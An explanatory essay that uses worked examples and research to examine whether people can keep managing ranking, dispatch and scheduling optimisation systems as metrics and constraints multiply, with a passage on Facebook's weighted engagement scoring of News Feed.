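# Can people keep managing optimisation systems with many metrics and constraints?

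## What are these systems, and what does managing one involve?

An optimisation system is software that searches a large set of possible actions for the one that gives the highest or lowest value of a measured quantity, the *objective*, while staying within limits called *constraints*. Social media companies use such systems to rank posts, delivery companies to match orders with couriers, airlines to schedule crews, and governments to allocate scarce goods. These working systems have many conflicting objectives, and the right answer may change within seconds, whereas a textbook exercise has one objective and a handful of constraints, and a student can check the answer by hand.

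Facebook's News Feed is a very large example. It is a *ranking system*, software that scores candidate items for each user and orders them by score. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) report in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* that each of over two billion users has more than a thousand candidate posts. Separate models predict how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or share it, and these predictions can favour different posts. For example, someone may be more likely to "like" a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. The software therefore has to combine the predictions into one score. Facebook's stated aim is long-term value for the user, which it gauges by surveying people on whether a post was worth their time.

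Courier dispatch allows less time for each decision. The Chinese company Meituan delivers more than 60 million orders a day. *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes software that matches new orders with couriers every 30 seconds in each city. Each round must finish in under ten seconds because the couriers keep moving. Customers want their food on time, merchants want it to arrive fresh, couriers want enough orders for a decent wage, and the company wants to keep its costs low. *Marginal-Cost Clustering for Courier Dispatch* (2026) tackles a version of the problem in which every order has a promised time window, a courier can hold only a few orders at once, and each extra courier on the road costs money.

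Crew scheduling is slower and has stricter rules. An airline must cover every flight with a crew at the lowest cost in wages, hotels and "deadhead" travel (crew flying as passengers to reach their next job). According to *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on such problems, commercial software handles monthly schedules with tens of thousands of flights. The rules resemble the sample set in *Variational Quantum Optimization Benchmark Suite for Airline Crew Pairing and More* (2025): at least 9.5 hours of rest between duties, at most five duties in a trip, no trip longer than four days, and every trip must start and end at the crew's home base. The airline cannot break the rest rule to save on hotels.

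### Three ways of combining goals

The software represents goals such as speed or user satisfaction as *metrics*, numbers that each track one aspect of how a system or its users are doing. Somebody then has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a video app must pick one of three videos for a user based on two metrics, predicted watch value and predicted satisfaction. Video A scores 10 for watch value and 0.2 for satisfaction, B scores 8 and 0.5, and C scores 6 and 0.9.

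None of the three videos beats another on both metrics. They form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options in which no metric can improve without another getting worse. A fourth video with 7 and 0.4 would fall outside it because B is better on both metrics, so comparing the numbers is enough to rule it out. Choosing among A, B and C also requires someone to decide how much satisfaction matters compared with watching.

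The most common way to combine metrics is a *weighted sum*. The software multiplies each metric by a number, called its *weight*, and adds the results into a single score. The trade outlet Social Media Today quoted a formula of this kind from Facebook's engineers, in which a post's value is the first prediction times its weight, plus the second times its weight, and so on. For the three videos, let the score be watch value + λ × satisfaction, where λ is the weight on satisfaction.

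| Weight λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | A |
| 5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | A |
| 5.5 | 11.1 | 10.75 | 10.95 | A |
| 6 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 11.4 | C |
| 7 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.3 | C |

A and C tie where 10 + 0.2λ = 6 + 0.9λ, which gives λ = 4/0.7, or about 5.71. A wins below that value and C wins above it. B never wins, because it beats A only when λ is above 6.67 and beats C only when λ is below 5. A product manager who thinks B is the sensible compromise therefore cannot get it by adjusting λ. As the manager raises λ from zero, the choice stays at A until about 5.71, then switches to the other extreme, C.

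A weighted sum can't pick B because it can only pick points on the outer edge, and B lies inside the straight line that joins A and C. Showing A four times in seven and C three times in seven gives an average satisfaction of 0.5, the same as B's, and an average watch value of about 8.3, slightly more than B's 8. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for exploring such trade-offs, calls a point like B "unsupported", which is the standard term. An app with millions of viewers could match B's average satisfaction by mixing A and C, but no individual viewer would get the compromise. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), linear weighting tends to produce extreme solutions, which makes it a risky choice when nobody knows the shape of the frontier beforehand. That shape is usually unknown in a large system.

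The alternative is to keep one *primary objective* and turn the other goals into constraints. "Maximise watch value, with satisfaction at least 0.5" rules out A and selects B. A constraint that keeps a secondary metric above or below a set level is called a *guardrail*. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes YouTube's recommendations this way, with a primary metric to maximise and a minimum for each secondary one. The guardrail at 0.5 is a *binding constraint*, meaning that it changes the chosen solution and relaxing it would improve the objective. Without it, the app would show A and gain two units of watch value. A guardrail at 0.1 would not bind, since A already meets it.

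If the guardrail is tightened to 0.9, only C qualifies, and watch value falls from 8 to 6. Relaxing it by 0.4, back to 0.5, regains those 2 units, or 5 units of watch value per unit of satisfaction. That rate is a rough *shadow price*, which is how much the objective would improve if a constraint were relaxed by one unit. It is rough because, with only three videos, watch value changes in jumps. Raising the guardrail from 0.5 to 0.51 already lowers watch value by the full 2 units, and raising it further to 0.9 has no additional effect. With thousands of options the steps are usually smaller, and a manager can use the shadow price to estimate roughly how much a small change in each limit would affect the objective.

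Constraints can reach compromises that weights miss. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) rates the constraint method as more robust than weighting when the frontier bends inwards, though more demanding to compute. But constraints can also rule out every option. If the guardrail is set at 0.95, for example, no video qualifies. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which compares such methods on structural design problems, lists this risk as the constraint method's main theoretical drawback. A manager who adds reasonable limits one at a time may end up with a set that no solution satisfies.

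Goals can also enter as *rules in a fixed order*. The strict version, which the tutorial *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) lists as the lexicographic method, optimises the most important metric first and uses the next one only to break ties. C wins if satisfaction comes first, and A wins if watch value does. Exact ties are rare among finely measured numbers, so the second goal may have no influence. Working systems tend to use a looser version in which software applies different rules at successive stages. Lada and colleagues describe how News Feed runs integrity checks, then uses a lightweight model to cut the candidates to about 500 posts, then does the main scoring, and then applies rules that stop one type of content from crowding out the rest. The order matters here too, because the better model in the main scoring stage never scores a post that the lightweight model has dropped.

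Real systems mix these forms. News Feed has a merged score inside a fixed sequence. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) covers repairing an airline's plan after a disruption. It combines delays, cancellations and missed connections into one total cost, and keeps the crew's rest rules as constraints that no saving can override. Choosing a form is a decision about goals, even when it looks technical, because the same three videos and two metrics gave A, B or C depending on the form.

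### How people find out whether a change helped

Suppose the app's managers move from A to B. They now need to know whether the change helped users and whether it helped the business. The standard method is the *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users the changed system and compares their metrics with everyone else's. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

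That is often too short. A company ultimately judges a change by its *north star metric*, a slow, high-level number such as retention, the share of subscribers who stay. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes the difficulty at Netflix. A subscription service can see who has stayed by the end of a test, but most product changes affect retention so little that only a very large experiment can detect the difference. Experimenters therefore use a *proxy metric*, which stands in for something people care about but cannot measure directly or soon enough. Engagement is the usual proxy for retention.

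A north star metric can be unreliable even in large experiments. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) analyses 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each arm. The north star, profit over the experiment and the four weeks after it, was the least reliable of 70 metrics. Only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects came from real differences between the experiments, compared with 76% for the median candidate proxy. These results may not hold on other platforms.

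Proxies still often work well. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The exceptions are concentrated in certain areas, including content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking scores of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, and a manager who relied on that result would have cancelled the change. After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

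### The four tasks of managing

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs the plan. For an optimisation system, control consists of four tasks.

**Saying what is wanted.** People must turn a purpose into an objective, weights and constraints. In the video example, a weight of 6 means that a full point of satisfaction is worth six units of watch value. Few managers have an opinion about that, but many could say that satisfaction should not drop below 0.5. At Meituan, Liang and colleagues call calibrating weights "laborious", partly because the scales of the metrics shift during the day. Couriers carry far more orders at lunchtime than in mid-afternoon, so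 a weight that suits noon may be wrong by three o'clock.

**Predicting what a change will do.** The effects of a change are hard to predict by intuition. In the airline recovery problem, a longer delay can lower the total cost because more passengers make their connections. Chang and colleagues note that on YouTube a seemingly unrelated change, such as a new feature in a prediction model, can push a secondary metric past its guardrail, and that metrics can also interact. Engineers therefore rely on trials to predict what a change will do. *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) describes how the American delivery company tries ideas in a simulated marketplace and then runs many rough experiments each week. The promising ones advance to a second group, which takes no more than three at a time to measure them more cleanly.

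**Noticing and diagnosing faults.** A system can meet every target and still perform badly. DoorDash used to run two separate systems. One set extra pay to draw couriers to busy areas, and the other assigned orders. Feng, Liao and Xie (2026), in *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization*, give the example of a Friday evening in San Francisco. The assignment software might bundle several orders per courier to save money, which slows deliveries. The pay software might then respond to the slow deliveries by spending more to attract couriers, possibly more than the bundling had saved. Also, once the pay system reached its supply targets, its calculations gave no value to attracting more couriers, even though that would still have sped up deliveries. DoorDash's engineers traced the fault to the split between the two systems and replaced it with a single optimisation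 problem, which is to minimise delivery time within a total budget. Delivery time is a proxy for how much customers will order in the long run.

**Correcting faults in time.** A repair has to take effect before the damage builds up. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, which will not keep a room warm even if its heater is powerful enough. Participants in a workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues said that a ranking change on a social network can take about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. A team that waits until it is certain may therefore leave a fault in place for months.

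None of the four tasks requires anyone to follow each decision. Chin and colleagues compare the manager to a shepherd, who can use a dog to move a flock without directing every sheep. At Meituan, experienced dispatchers once assigned orders by hand. Software now calculates possible courier routes more than 48 million times a minute at the midday peak, too many for any dispatcher to review. Decision makers instead adjust an offset to the target for each goal, which lets them steer the averages without knowing why a particular courier got a particular order. For example, a larger offset on punctuality raises the weight the software gives to punctuality whenever results fall short. The company reports that average delivery time has fallen by about 21% since it introduced the system.

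The courier may well want to know, though. Control depends on who is asking and about which goal, and Chin and colleagues stress that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. A manager who answers for average delivery time needs reliable aggregates, but an official who must justify refusing one applicant needs the reasons for that refusal, which aggregates don't provide.

People have lost the ability to manage a system when, despite serious effort and the authority to act, they persistently fail at one of the four tasks for a goal they are responsible for. They cannot express the goal in a form that makes the system serve it, their forecasts of what a change will do are no better than guesses, serious faults go unnoticed or unexplained, or repairs come too late or create new faults as fast as they remove old ones. One bad result is not enough, because control does not require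 certainty. The test includes effort because a company that understands a fault but leaves it alone to protect its revenue still has the ability to manage the system. An agency with two analysts where it needs twenty has a staffing problem. Blaming complexity requires grounds for thinking that the same people, with the same time and powers, would have coped with fewer metrics and constraints.

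## Why might more metrics and constraints make a system harder to manage?

One reason more metrics might make a system harder to manage is that the number of combinations to test grows quickly when their weights interact. Suppose a ranking system adds up ten metrics, and its engineers want to try ten values for each weight. If the best value of each weight depends on all the others, they have 10^10, or ten billion, combinations to compare, and an eleventh weight would multiply that by ten. (Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so they can fix one weight at 1, but that still leaves a billion combinations for ten metrics.) A platform that runs 100,000 experiments a year would need 100,000 years to test all ten billion one at a time. If the weights work in five independent pairs, the engineers can search one pair at a time, which takes 5 × 100 = 500 trials. If every weight works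 independently, they need only 10 × 10 = 100 trials, and an eleventh weight adds ten more.

Engineers avoid searching all ten billion combinations. At YouTube, for example, they search for weights in groups. Where results change smoothly around the current settings, engineers can also fit a curve. A quadratic curve in ten weights has 66 coefficients (one constant, ten slopes, ten curvatures and 45 interactions), so testing 66 well-chosen settings would be enough to fit it if the measurements were exact. Curve fitting fails where results jump, as in the three-video example.

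The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of metrics. Ten metrics form 45 pairs, twenty form 190 and forty form 780. In each pair, the effect of changing one metric's weight may depend on the weight of the other. Testing a single pair takes four groups of users: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate is noisier than the estimate of a single change's effect. Detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes about four times as many users as detecting the effect itself, and detecting one half that size takes about sixteen times as many.

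Guardrails cause a different problem when a team reads the results of an A/B test. Even if a change has no effect, the two groups will differ slightly by chance. Suppose the team sets its thresholds so that each guardrail gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless changes. With twenty independent guardrails, about 64% of harmless changes will set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95^20).

The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the twenty guardrails then gives a false alarm on only 0.25% of harmless changes, and just under 5% of harmless changes set off any alarm. However, the team misses more real harms. If a change damages one metric badly enough for the original test to detect it 80% of the time, the same test with the stricter threshold detects it about 37% of the time (for a one-sided test with normally distributed errors). Getting back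 to 80% takes a little over twice as many users.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues that this correction shouldn't be applied to guardrails. A false positive on a success metric, one that the change is meant to improve, can cause a bad launch, while a false alarm on a guardrail can only block a good change. The paper therefore keeps the stricter threshold for success metrics and recommends larger samples so that guardrails block fewer good changes.

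*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out a rule under which a team launches a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail is significantly "non-inferior", meaning that the data rule out a decline larger than some tolerated margin. Each guardrail test can keep a 5% significance level as guardrails are added, because a harmful change still has to pass the test for the guardrail it harms. But a harmless change has to pass every test. With twenty tests that each pass harmless changes 80% of the time, only about 1% of harmless changes pass them all. Raising each test's pass rate to 99% increases that to about 82%, but requires roughly two and a half times as many users.

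| Guardrails | Pairs | Harmless changes that set off a false alarm (5% each) | Harmless changes that pass every non-inferiority test (80% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 45 | 40% | 11% |
| 20 | 190 | 64% | 1% |
| 40 | 780 | 87% | 0.01% |

The percentages are calculated for independent guardrails, but real metrics are rarely independent. If twenty guardrails form four groups of five, and the metrics in each group always move together, the false-alarm rate is the same as for four independent guardrails, about 19%.

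### When one part changes another

The arithmetic doesn't show how many of the 190 pairs interact. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argue that potentially all of them do in systems that learn from data. A machine-learning model sets the importance of all its inputs together to fit the data. If the values of one input change, the best importance for each of the others may change too, so engineers can't improve one input in isolation. The researchers called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle also covers learning settings and the choice of training data.

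When models are entangled, fixing one part of a system can make another part worse. If one team's signal has a consistent error, another team's model may learn to compensate for it, and that model's predictions will go wrong when the first team fixes the signal. Engineers can also stack corrections on top of an existing model until improving any one layer makes the whole system worse. Two systems can affect each other without sharing code. If one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, a change to either alters what users click, and those clicks feed back into both. A ranking system like News Feed has a separate prediction for each kind of reaction, so adding a metric often means adding a model that can disturb the others.

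Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience with live systems and did not measure how often entanglement causes trouble or how large its effects are. Changing one part of a system may change the others by too little to matter. The paper also recommends keeping models separate where a problem divides naturally, and monitoring how predictions change for different slices of the data.

A more general argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, representing outside disturbances, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the cell where they meet. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in a column, so the same response to different disturbances always gives different outcomes.

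Ashby's example has nine rows, one for each disturbance, and three columns, one for each response. No column contains the same outcome twice. The regulator can therefore keep the outcome constant for at most three rows, using a different column each time. At the fourth row it must reuse a column, which gives a different outcome. Nine rows therefore produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. This is the basis of Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. If each new metric brings new ways for a system to go wrong, and the managers have no new responses, they will have less control over the results.

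The weak point is the assumption about columns, because one response often deals with many disturbances. Undoing the latest software change can fix a fault in any of twenty metrics. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment by increasing or decreasing its random movements. The entry also adds a term for passive buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response, as a tortoise's shell does. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology". That seems fair, since the result follows from how Ashby sets up the table. Whether a given ranking system resembles the table is an empirical question.

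More metrics can also help managers, since a fault that nobody measures is hard to counter. But *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), which applies Ashby's law to the oversight of AI agents, points out that a legal condition comes under control only when someone can measure it, a channel reports it, a decision rule uses it, and an intervention follows. A dashboard metric that triggers no decision gives managers more to read without giving them more control.

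After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) describes interactive complexity as the point where no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects other parts. When a system has both properties, small failures combine in ways nobody expected and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that such systems will inevitably have some accidents, which he called "normal".

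He also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one can interact with the system's other parts. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. Similarly, a guardrail that a company adds after an incident can conflict with existing guardrails. Software can also fail very fast. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

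Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that the two properties are dangerous but reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which is among the least effective. Other remedies make the system simpler. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it matters. Designers can also limit damage without predicting its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship. Running an A/B test on 1% of users similarly limits the harm from faults that nobody foresaw.

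### Goals that the metrics leave out

These arguments all suggest keeping the number of metrics small, but a theorem about incomplete objectives suggests including more. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world but can put only J of them into the objective, where J is smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The software moves the world step by step towards the highest value of the objective it can reach, and nothing in its instructions protects the omitted attributes.

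The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content, and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, as these are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 and the other two at 6, for a true value of 18. As the software shifts resources towards the two measured attributes, it may pass through the point where all four equal 5 and true value reaches its maximum of 20. But the objective can still rise, so the software continues until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. True value has then fallen to about 14.1, while the objective has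 more than doubled.

If the process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the software could raise the objective by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an included one.

The harm from leaving attributes out of an objective depends on how low those attributes can fall. The main theorem requires compactness, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push true value to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of included attributes and every search method.

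The harm from optimising an incomplete metric depends heavily on how far the omitted features can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where true value is x + y and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If neither can go below zero, software that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. True value is then about 4.25, which is a loss if both features started at 3 (a total of 6) but a gain if both started at 2 (a total of 4). If beauty could fall to −10, the same software would lower it by ten more units to gain about 0.07 units of happiness, and true value would end near −5.7.

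Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of value that has a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly fail in such cases. His alternative condition is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When this holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Managers can at least discuss whether the condition holds for, say, community well-being. Neither version shows how soon the decline begins, and a proxy may work well for years before it fails.

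Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while the software improves the others, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain. But the software then has to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is how much true value rises per unit of resource spent on an attribute. In the recommender example, a unit of resource initially adds twice as much value when spent on revenue or engagement quality as it does on the other two attributes. The designers' objective is therefore right at first, but becomes wrong once all four attributes reach 5.

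This second remedy works only if the software doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. Combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state. But Neth points out that this would require people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and they were using a proxy because they couldn't. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping optimisation when things get worse. Even this is hard when the effects arrive late or something else may have caused the decline.

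In the recommender example, each attribute added to the objective helps, but people end up better off than they started only when all four are included. True value starts at 18 and ends at 10 with one attribute in the objective, about 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. A guardrail on an omitted attribute can also help, because it keeps the attribute from falling to its minimum and nobody has to choose a weight for it.

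However, the model leaves out the difficulties of adding metrics. Its human principal knows exactly what is valuable, reads the state of the world without error, and never has to deal with 190 interactions or a 64% chance of a false alarm. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a short list of metrics, but we can't use it to decide how long the list should be. Neth adds that even several proxies can leave out something nobody knows how to measure.

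### Why a long list may still be manageable

The counting arguments are most worrying when everything affects everything else. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that most complex systems are not like that. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through their overall state.

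Simon described a well-insulated building with fairly good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures start out uneven, within a few hours every cubicle in a room is at almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. One thermometer per room is then enough. If twenty metrics divide in the same way into four groups of five, managers check ten pairs of metrics within each group and six pairs of groups, which makes 46 checks instead of 190.

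Another of his examples was a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief needs about five hundred. Both safes have ten dials, but the clicks give the thief separate feedback on each one.

The weak links still matter eventually. The whole building reaches one temperature after a few days, so a manager who watches a single room for an afternoon would miss the slow drift. A company can draw the boundaries in the wrong place, as DoorDash did when it kept courier pay and order assignment in separate systems. Simon suggested that the world may look decomposable partly because people fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't.

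Constraints also have the advantage that only the binding ones affect the solution. In a linear problem, where every effect is proportional to its cause, the best solution is generally at a corner of the permitted region. With ten adjustable quantities and a thousand limits, ten limits typically bind at that corner. The other 990 have a shadow price of zero, so a manager who wants to know why the system produced this solution can ignore them for now.

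Shadow prices also summarise a lot of information in a few numbers. At the best state in the recommender example, raising the resource limit from 100 to 101 would raise total true value from 20 to about 20.1, whichever attribute receives the extra unit, so the shadow price is about 0.1. A manager can use that figure to decide whether more resources are worth buying, without tracing how the software would allocate them. Electricity markets use shadow prices as actual prices.

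These summaries hold only near the current solution. A limit that has no effect in mid-afternoon may bind at lunchtime, so managers can't simply delete the 990. Binding limits can also be hard to spot when the options are discrete. In the three-video example, a guardrail of 0.3 on satisfaction makes the app show video B, which scores 0.5. Because B clears the guardrail by 0.2, the guardrail appears not to bind, but without it the app would show A. To find out whether such a limit binds, someone has to remove it and solve the problem again.

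### Coupling, correlation and speed of feedback

Whether people can manage a long list of metrics and constraints depends mostly on *coupling*, the degree to which the effect of one change depends on others. With ten trial values per weight, tuning fifty independent weights takes 500 trials. Tuning five fully coupled weights takes 100,000 (10^5), or 200 times as many, because every combination has to be tried. A team can measure coupling by comparing the effect of two changes made together with the sum of their separate effects. If two changes each raise watch time by 1%, the team can manage them separately if together they raise it by 2%, but not if together they raise it by only 0.3%.

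*Correlation between metrics* affects how many separate things managers have to watch. Twenty metrics that rise and fall together cause few extra false alarms, but they add little protection, because they probably leave out the same goals. Metrics that usually move in opposite directions are harder to manage, because improving one tends to push another towards its guardrail. A team can estimate these correlations from past experiments, but has to keep checking them. Sculley and colleagues warn that learning methods often can't tell which of two correlated inputs is the cause, and Neth notes that a correlation may disappear once software optimises one of the pair.

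*Speed of feedback* determines how much coupling a team can cope with. If results arrive overnight and engineers can undo a change in minutes, they can correct many interactions they failed to predict. If each experiment lasts three months, they get only four rounds a year. Teams can test uncoupled changes in the same round without confusing the results, but they have to test strongly coupled changes jointly or one after another. Slow metrics such as retention are hard to speed up, so a company that cares about them usually gains more by reducing coupling than by trying to get results faster.

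## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by many weighted metrics?

Outsiders rarely see how managers run a large ranking system, but in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress a large collection of the company's internal documents, which news organisations later obtained. The documents include launch notes, test results and arguments among staff about how News Feed should rank posts. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work on limiting harmful content, warns in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that many of the documents are off-the-cuff posts by people who had no part in the decisions. Launch notes and test results are therefore better evidence than one employee's comment.

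### The pipeline that Facebook published

Facebook (2021) described in January of that year how the software builds a feed. It first collects every post that a user's friends, groups and pages have shared since the user last logged in. It adds recent posts that it ranked earlier but the user never saw, and older posts on which friends have since started a conversation. After the integrity checks and the cut to about 500 posts, the main scoring stage gives each remaining post a value V, the weighted sum of its predictions:

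V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is a prediction, such as the probability that this user will comment on this post, and each w is its weight. Facebook's engineers chose a plain sum for "simplicity and tractability". Another advantage is that actions the user rarely takes have little influence, because their predicted probabilities are close to zero. The company surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful and uses the answers to guide the weights.

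Anyone who knows the weights can work out how changing one affects a given post's score, but the predictions are much harder to follow. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), reports that Facebook says its software can use more than 10,000 signals to make these predictions. Lada and colleagues, who worked on the system, call it "incredibly complex, with many layers".

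### Counting meaningful interactions

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and users had been writing fewer original posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal found, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. Teams studied the decline, but a data scientist wrote in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined". Their best guess was that video and other professional content had contributed.

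In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that News Feed would put more emphasis on interactions between friends and family. Facebook called the new metric *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. In internal memos and training videos, staff also described the change as a way to reverse the decline in engagement.

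Facebook set the first weights in little more than a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report based on the documents. The scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

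Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP earned 30 points. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An insult of five different words from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points.

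Suppose News Feed gives a like a weight of 1, an emoji reaction 5 and a long comment 30, and multiplies each weight by the predicted chance of that response. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of reacting with an emoji and a 0.5% chance of writing a long comment, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40. A political post with chances of 5%, 4% and 2% scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.85. The political post ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

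Facebook counted each reaction such as "love", "haha" or "angry" as five likes because choosing one takes an extra step, which the company saw as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Merrill and Oremus add that it often set high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. In public, Facebook said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

Facebook based the weights partly on research. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a plain reshare counted five times as much as a like. The company also analysed experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how many original posts people would go on to write. A single set of weights therefore had to reflect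 both what users found meaningful and what kept them posting, which can differ.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company tested the scale three times before launch, at various strengths, on a subset of users. Such tests can show how users respond to a new ranking, but are much worse at showing how publishers and politicians will respond, because few will rewrite their posts for a ranking that only a small share of their audience sees.

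By autumn 2018, after the launch, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, had complained to Facebook that divisive posts did well while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own researchers found a similar pattern. In November 2018 they reported that negative comments on links to BuzzFeed were associated with more clicks, as they were for 13 other popular publishers and sites. A political party in Poland told Facebook that the ranking change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

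These complaints don't prove that MSI made politics angrier. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Hagey and Horwitz report that the change also had benefits, since content shared by close connections was more trustworthy and users found it more meaningful. But Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users also said their feeds had got worse.

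### Three years of the angry reaction

Before the 2018 launch, one employee asked whether counting each reaction as five likes would produce a feed with more "controversial than agreeable content" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2021). An employee also warned that the weights could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." The warnings were right about the danger but included no estimate of its size.

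In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction from five times that of a like to four times. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts with political or health misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. "Haha" and "wow" also appeared more often on toxic content and misinformation. Staff proposed lowering the weight of these reactions to that of a like, or to zero. They described this as an easier fix than building software to recognise toxic comments.

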